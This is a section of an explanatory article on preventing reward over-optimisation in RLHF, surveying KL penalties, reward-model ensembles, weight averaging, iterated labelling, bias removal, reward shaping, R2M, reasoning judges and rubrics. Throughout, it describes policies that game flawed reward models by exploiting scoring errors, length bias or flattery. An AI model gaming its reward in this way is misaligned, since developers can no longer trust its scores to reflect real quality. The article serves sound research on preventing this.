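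Other recipes drop the penalty, mostly for training models to reason. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, which omits the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restraining it is unnecessary. DAPO's reward comes from checking whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, so there is no learned score to exploit, though a policy may still find flaws in the checker. The argument doesn't carry over to rewards learned from people's preferences, where a developer who removes the penalty has to rely on stopping in time or on a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes.

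## Can a better reward model prevent it?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can follow the reward model's errors, but developers can also try to reduce the errors themselves. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons raise the peak in quality, but quality still declines afterwards. Other methods combine several reward models, collect new labels as the policy changes, or alter the score. Most of these delay over-optimisation, and a few have prevented any fall in quality over the range that researchers tested.

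### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on the same comparisons usually agree about responses like those the labellers saw. They agree less about unfamiliar responses, because the comparisons contain little information about how to score them. An ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same response, makes this disagreement visible. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into one reward:

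$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{uncertainty}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

Worst-case scoring uses only the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted scoring starts from the mean and subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. With three reward models, invented scores and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rules give:

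| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 6.0, 5.5, 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.42 |

Averaging the three reward models' scores puts the exploit that fools only one of them above the sound answer, because its single score of 6 outweighs its two low scores. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring both rank that exploit below the sound answer. None of these methods helps against the exploit that fools all three models.

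Worst-case scoring can also penalise good answers. If a good answer in an unusual style scored 5, 3 and 1.5, it would rank below the sound answer even though two of the three models scored it higher.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. Their gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five proxies of the same size, which ranged from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters between ensembles. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among real labellers.

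The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set, so the shape of the gold reward curves is more informative. Gold reward never fell under worst-case or uncertainty-weighted scoring, but it did fall under mean scoring when the labels were noisy.

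Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it in these runs without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which kept quality considerably lower.

Disagreement between the proxies during training helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% under uncertainty weighting. The policy trained on the mean had apparently moved towards responses that some proxies scored too highly. An ensemble of four proxies did noticeably better than an ensemble of three, and adding a fifth helped little.

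### Errors that the models share

The members of these ensembles were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the training data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also built ensembles from separately pretrained language models. These generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds did better than single reward models. Several kinds of reward hacking still occurred because all the members made similar errors.

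The model of random errors used earlier shows why variety matters more than numbers. If $n$ reward models have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the error in their mean has a variance of

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

If quality and each reward model's error both have a variance of 1, half of any gain in a single model's score reflects better quality. Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 raises that share to 63%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. With a correlation of 0.2, five models reach 74%.

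Pretraining the reward models separately can't remove every error they share, because some errors come from the labels. If labellers tend to choose flattering answers, all the models will learn to reward flattery, and the low variance between their scores will look like confidence.

Ensembles also take more compute, because every member has to score every response. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 proposal for merging the parts of a reward model, reviews some designs that need less. One attaches several scoring layers to a single shared language model. Another gives each member its own small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, which earlier work found more effective against reward hacking. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' result, because members that share nearly all their parameters are likely to make similar errors.

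Weight averaging avoids the extra scoring altogether. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models and average their parameters, so that parameter $\phi$ of the combined model is

$$\phi=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\phi_i.$$

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. If each reward model were a weighted sum of the same features, the averaged model's score would equal the mean of the original models' scores. Neural networks are not linear, so its score can differ from that mean, and Ramé and colleagues report that averaging the weights works better than averaging the scores. But the averaged model outputs only one score, so the developer loses the measure of disagreement between models that uncertainty weighting depends on.

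### New labels for the policy's own responses

Reward models contain no information about responses that nobody has compared, however a developer combines them. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's output adds that information.

In the earlier example of response length, labellers had compared answers of 50 to 150 words, and the reward model's score kept rising for answers beyond that range. It would predict that a 300-word answer beats a 200-word answer 88% of the time, but according to the gold rewards, people would choose the 200-word answer 73% of the time. Once the policy starts to write 300-word answers, new labels will reveal the mistake, and a reward model retrained on them can learn that quality falls beyond 200 words.

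Ziegler and colleagues tested this with human labellers by training one policy with labels collected throughout training and another with labels only for the original model's responses. Labellers preferred the first policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. But these were the same labellers who favoured copied sentences, so that policy may have won partly because it was better at satisfying their habits. New labels make the reward model match labellers' choices more closely, but they don't correct mistakes in those choices.

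Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much repeated labelling would help. Suppose that a policy covers the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the constants $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(a-b\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k.$$

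The extra rounds add $b\,d\log k$, which cancels part of the bend that $b$ causes but leaves $a$ unchanged. The peak, where the slope is zero, moves to $k$ times the distance, or $k^2$ times as many nats, and becomes $k$ times as high. With an $a/b$ of 3, four rounds would move it from 55 nats to about 870 and quadruple the gain. That improvement is implausibly large, and Gao and colleagues expected the rule to fail beyond some number of rounds.

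Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds and found much smaller returns. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their main proxy reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the labels in place of people. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labelled each pair of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy and then a new policy.

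After one round, gold reward collapsed once divergence passed about 200 nats and fell below zero, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. The gains had begun to flatten by the third round, though, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant the team used.

The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. This gave the last proxy four times as much data as the first, so the improvement could have come from quantity alone. But a variant that discarded the old comparisons each time, so that every proxy had the same amount of data, also prevented the collapse. Newer labels therefore helped even without more data, and keeping the old ones helped further.

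The starting point for each round also mattered, and restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous policy, over-optimisation in an early round did lasting damage, because the policy's entropy had fallen too far for a better reward model to repair it. In the third and fourth rounds, the policy's average gold reward never rose above zero. Gao and colleagues' derivation also assumes a continuous run, but each round covers only a short distance. Wolf and colleagues' rounds were long enough to pass the peak, so a developer who wants to continue from the last policy should stop each round early.

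The study also compared ways of combining the proxies from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or their weights worked about as well as using the newest proxy alone. This is a harder test than Ramé and colleagues had in mind, because each proxy had learned from a different policy's responses. With 160-million-parameter proxies, score averaging and worst-case scoring did much better, and by the fourth round they worked nearly as well as training on all the data.

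### Removing a known bias

If a developer already knows that a reward model overrates long answers, correcting that bias directly may take less work than collecting new labels. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this in *ODIN* by giving the reward model two outputs. The two are trained to predict people's choices together, while one is pushed to track length and the other to be unrelated to it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that explicitly estimating and correcting length bias often works better than general training for robustness.

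Removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose that a reward model adds up quality, length and confident tone with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, and that all three vary independently, with a normal distribution and a variance of 1, across the reference model's responses. For a policy that maximises this reward within a KL budget of $K$ nats, each feature rises by its weight times

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\text{sum of squared weights}}}.$$

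With a budget of 4.5 nats, the results before and after removing length from the reward are:

| Feature | Rise with length rewarded | Rise with length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Length | 2.0 | 0 |
| Confident tone | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The correction is worthwhile because it improves quality by a third. But confident tone also rises by a third, because the policy uses the freed divergence to increase everything that still raises the reward. If the developer holds $\beta$ fixed instead of the divergence, confident tone stays at 1.0 in this example. The side effect can be larger in practice, as it was with Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

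This kind of correction works only on a bias that someone has identified and can measure. Nobody would have thought to separate quality from mentions of goblins before those mentions appeared. Wang and colleagues point to methods that find unknown errors by training the reward model against a policy that searches for its weaknesses, much as Beigi and colleagues trained their Auditor.

### Making high scores worth less

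Reward shaping changes how much the policy gains from a high score without changing the reward model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Wang and colleagues summarise the aim as a reward that is centred, has an upper limit and rises more slowly at high scores. One function with these properties is $\sigma(r-r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the score of an ordinary response.

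The earlier example had an ordinary answer, a better one and an exploit, with proxy rewards of 1, 3 and 6. With $r_0$ at 1, the shaped rewards are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99. The exploit's lead over the better answer shrinks from 3 points to 0.11, while the better answer still leads the ordinary one by 0.38.

| Reward | $\beta$ | Better answer | Exploit | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 21% | 9% | 1.33 |
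| Shaped | 0.1 | 66% | 20% | 2.12 |
| Shaped | 0.02 | 3% | 97% | 0.11 |

With a suitable penalty, shaping raises the best average gold reward from about 1.33 to 2.12. But the function never changes the order of the scores, so the exploit still ranks first, and with a weak enough penalty the policy ends up producing it nearly every time. Shaping also can't distinguish an overrated response from an excellent one, so the policy would have gained little extra reward by preferring the response that scored 6, even if that response had deserved its score.

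### Scoring with the policy's activations

New human labels are slow to collect, so several recent methods update the reward model without them. Huang and colleagues, who described the reward model that learned to favour apologies, propose one called R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model). It gives the reward model the policy's final-layer activations for each response as well as the text. These activations change as the policy trains, so they give the reward model information about how the policy has changed that the text doesn't contain.

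R2M adds a small attention module that picks out the useful parts of the activations and combines them with the reward model's own representation of the response. In most experiments, the policy generates a group of eight responses to each prompt. After every policy update, R2M trains the reward model on the highest-scoring response in each group as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within a group. Only the attention module and the scoring layer change, so the updates take little extra time or memory.

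The results below are for policies trained with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Language models judged the policies in two tests. The first was AlpacaEval, where the Llama policy's win rates are corrected for length. In the second, GPT-4 compared a Pythia policy's summaries with the original summaries from Reddit.

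| Reward model during training | AlpacaEval win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, without activations | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The Llama policy's answers were also shorter with R2M than with a fixed reward model, so a judge bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers replaced the activations with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 25.4%, which is good evidence that the activations contain useful information. With the Llama policy, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

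It is less clear that R2M prevents over-optimisation. Huang and colleagues compare finished policies and don't track gold reward during training, so a higher win rate could come from a higher peak, a later one or both. They also offer a theorem in which the reward model's average error is at most

$$C+\Delta L\ \text{ for a fixed reward model},\qquad \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C+\Delta L\ \text{ for R2M}.$$

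Here $\gamma$ measures how closely the combined representation matches an ideal one, $\Delta$ is how far the policy's responses have drifted, and $C$ and $L$ are constants. A smaller upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller. Drift causes over-optimisation, but the term that grows with it, $\Delta L$, is the same in both bounds.

R2M also takes its labels from the reward model's own scores. If an exploit scores highest in its group, R2M labels it as the chosen response and trains the reward model to favour it more. In the summarisation results, win rate fell from 75.3% to 66.9% when the scoring layer learned from its own labels without the activations, which shows that this kind of updating can do harm. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about policies and evaluators that adapt to each other. Without human preference data from outside the loop, both can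 settle on the same shortcut.

### Reward models that reason

A reward model can also write out its reasoning before judging a response, which should help when the response needs checking. But in the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges usually produced worse policies, even though they were more accurate. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports the same result, but its evidence is an early version of that study, so it isn't an independent finding.

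In the final version of that study, policies reached a higher peak with judges that answered directly than with reasoning judges in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. From peak to final checkpoint, policies lost an average of 60 points with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

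More training could make a reasoning judge less effective at training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge matched 79.2% of the gold model's verdicts after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the 250-step version trained a better policy. Using a larger judge helped more dependably. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter direct judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak score from 1488 to 1719.

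The case against reasoning is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The gold model also answered directly, so it may favour the same kinds of stories as the direct judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best checkpoints. It preferred the story from the checkpoint trained with a direct judge in 42 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint trained with a direct judge began with the same line.

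### Rubrics

Rubrics replace one overall verdict with a list of requirements. For a question about medication, the list might include naming a dangerous interaction, asking about other medicines and saying when to see a doctor. The reward is then a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_j w_j\,s_j(x,y),$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the response meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. This caps the reward, and an extra paragraph of padding earns nothing unless it meets another requirement.

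Wang and colleagues report that checklists written for each instruction make models follow instructions more reliably, and that developers now use rubrics in healthcare, scientific reasoning and research tasks. They give no figures for how long such rewards delay over-optimisation. In principle, a rubric has the same weakness as any other compressed score, because very different responses can earn the same mark. For example, an answer that meets all three requirements above but invents a dose would get full marks.

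A language model usually decides whether a response meets each requirement in a rubric, so the model's biases can enter the reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gold scores eventually fell even when the training judge had rubrics.

### Has the peak gone, or only moved?

Coste and colleagues' cautious ensembles come closest to removing the peak, but a flat curve can also mean that the test ended too soon. With the constants used earlier for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, so a test that runs to 8.4 nats would show the decline. Halving $b$ moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach. A method that only halved $b$ would therefore appear to eliminate over-optimisation in the same test.

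This hardly matters for best-of-n, since nobody will sample the 200 billion responses needed to reach 25 nats. Reinforcement learning can pass 25 nats early in a run and continue for hundreds more. In that setting, the ensembles still needed a KL penalty, and the gold reward still declined somewhat after four rounds of new labels. No experiment described here has eliminated over-optimisation in unrestrained reinforcement learning, even when measured by a synthetic gold reward.

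Ensembles, weight averaging and reward shaping make better use of existing comparisons, so they can't reveal that labellers would dislike a response that every reward model scores highly. New human labels for the current policy's responses can reveal such errors. A developer who can afford only a few labels could collect them for the highest-scoring responses, where an undetected error would do the most harm.
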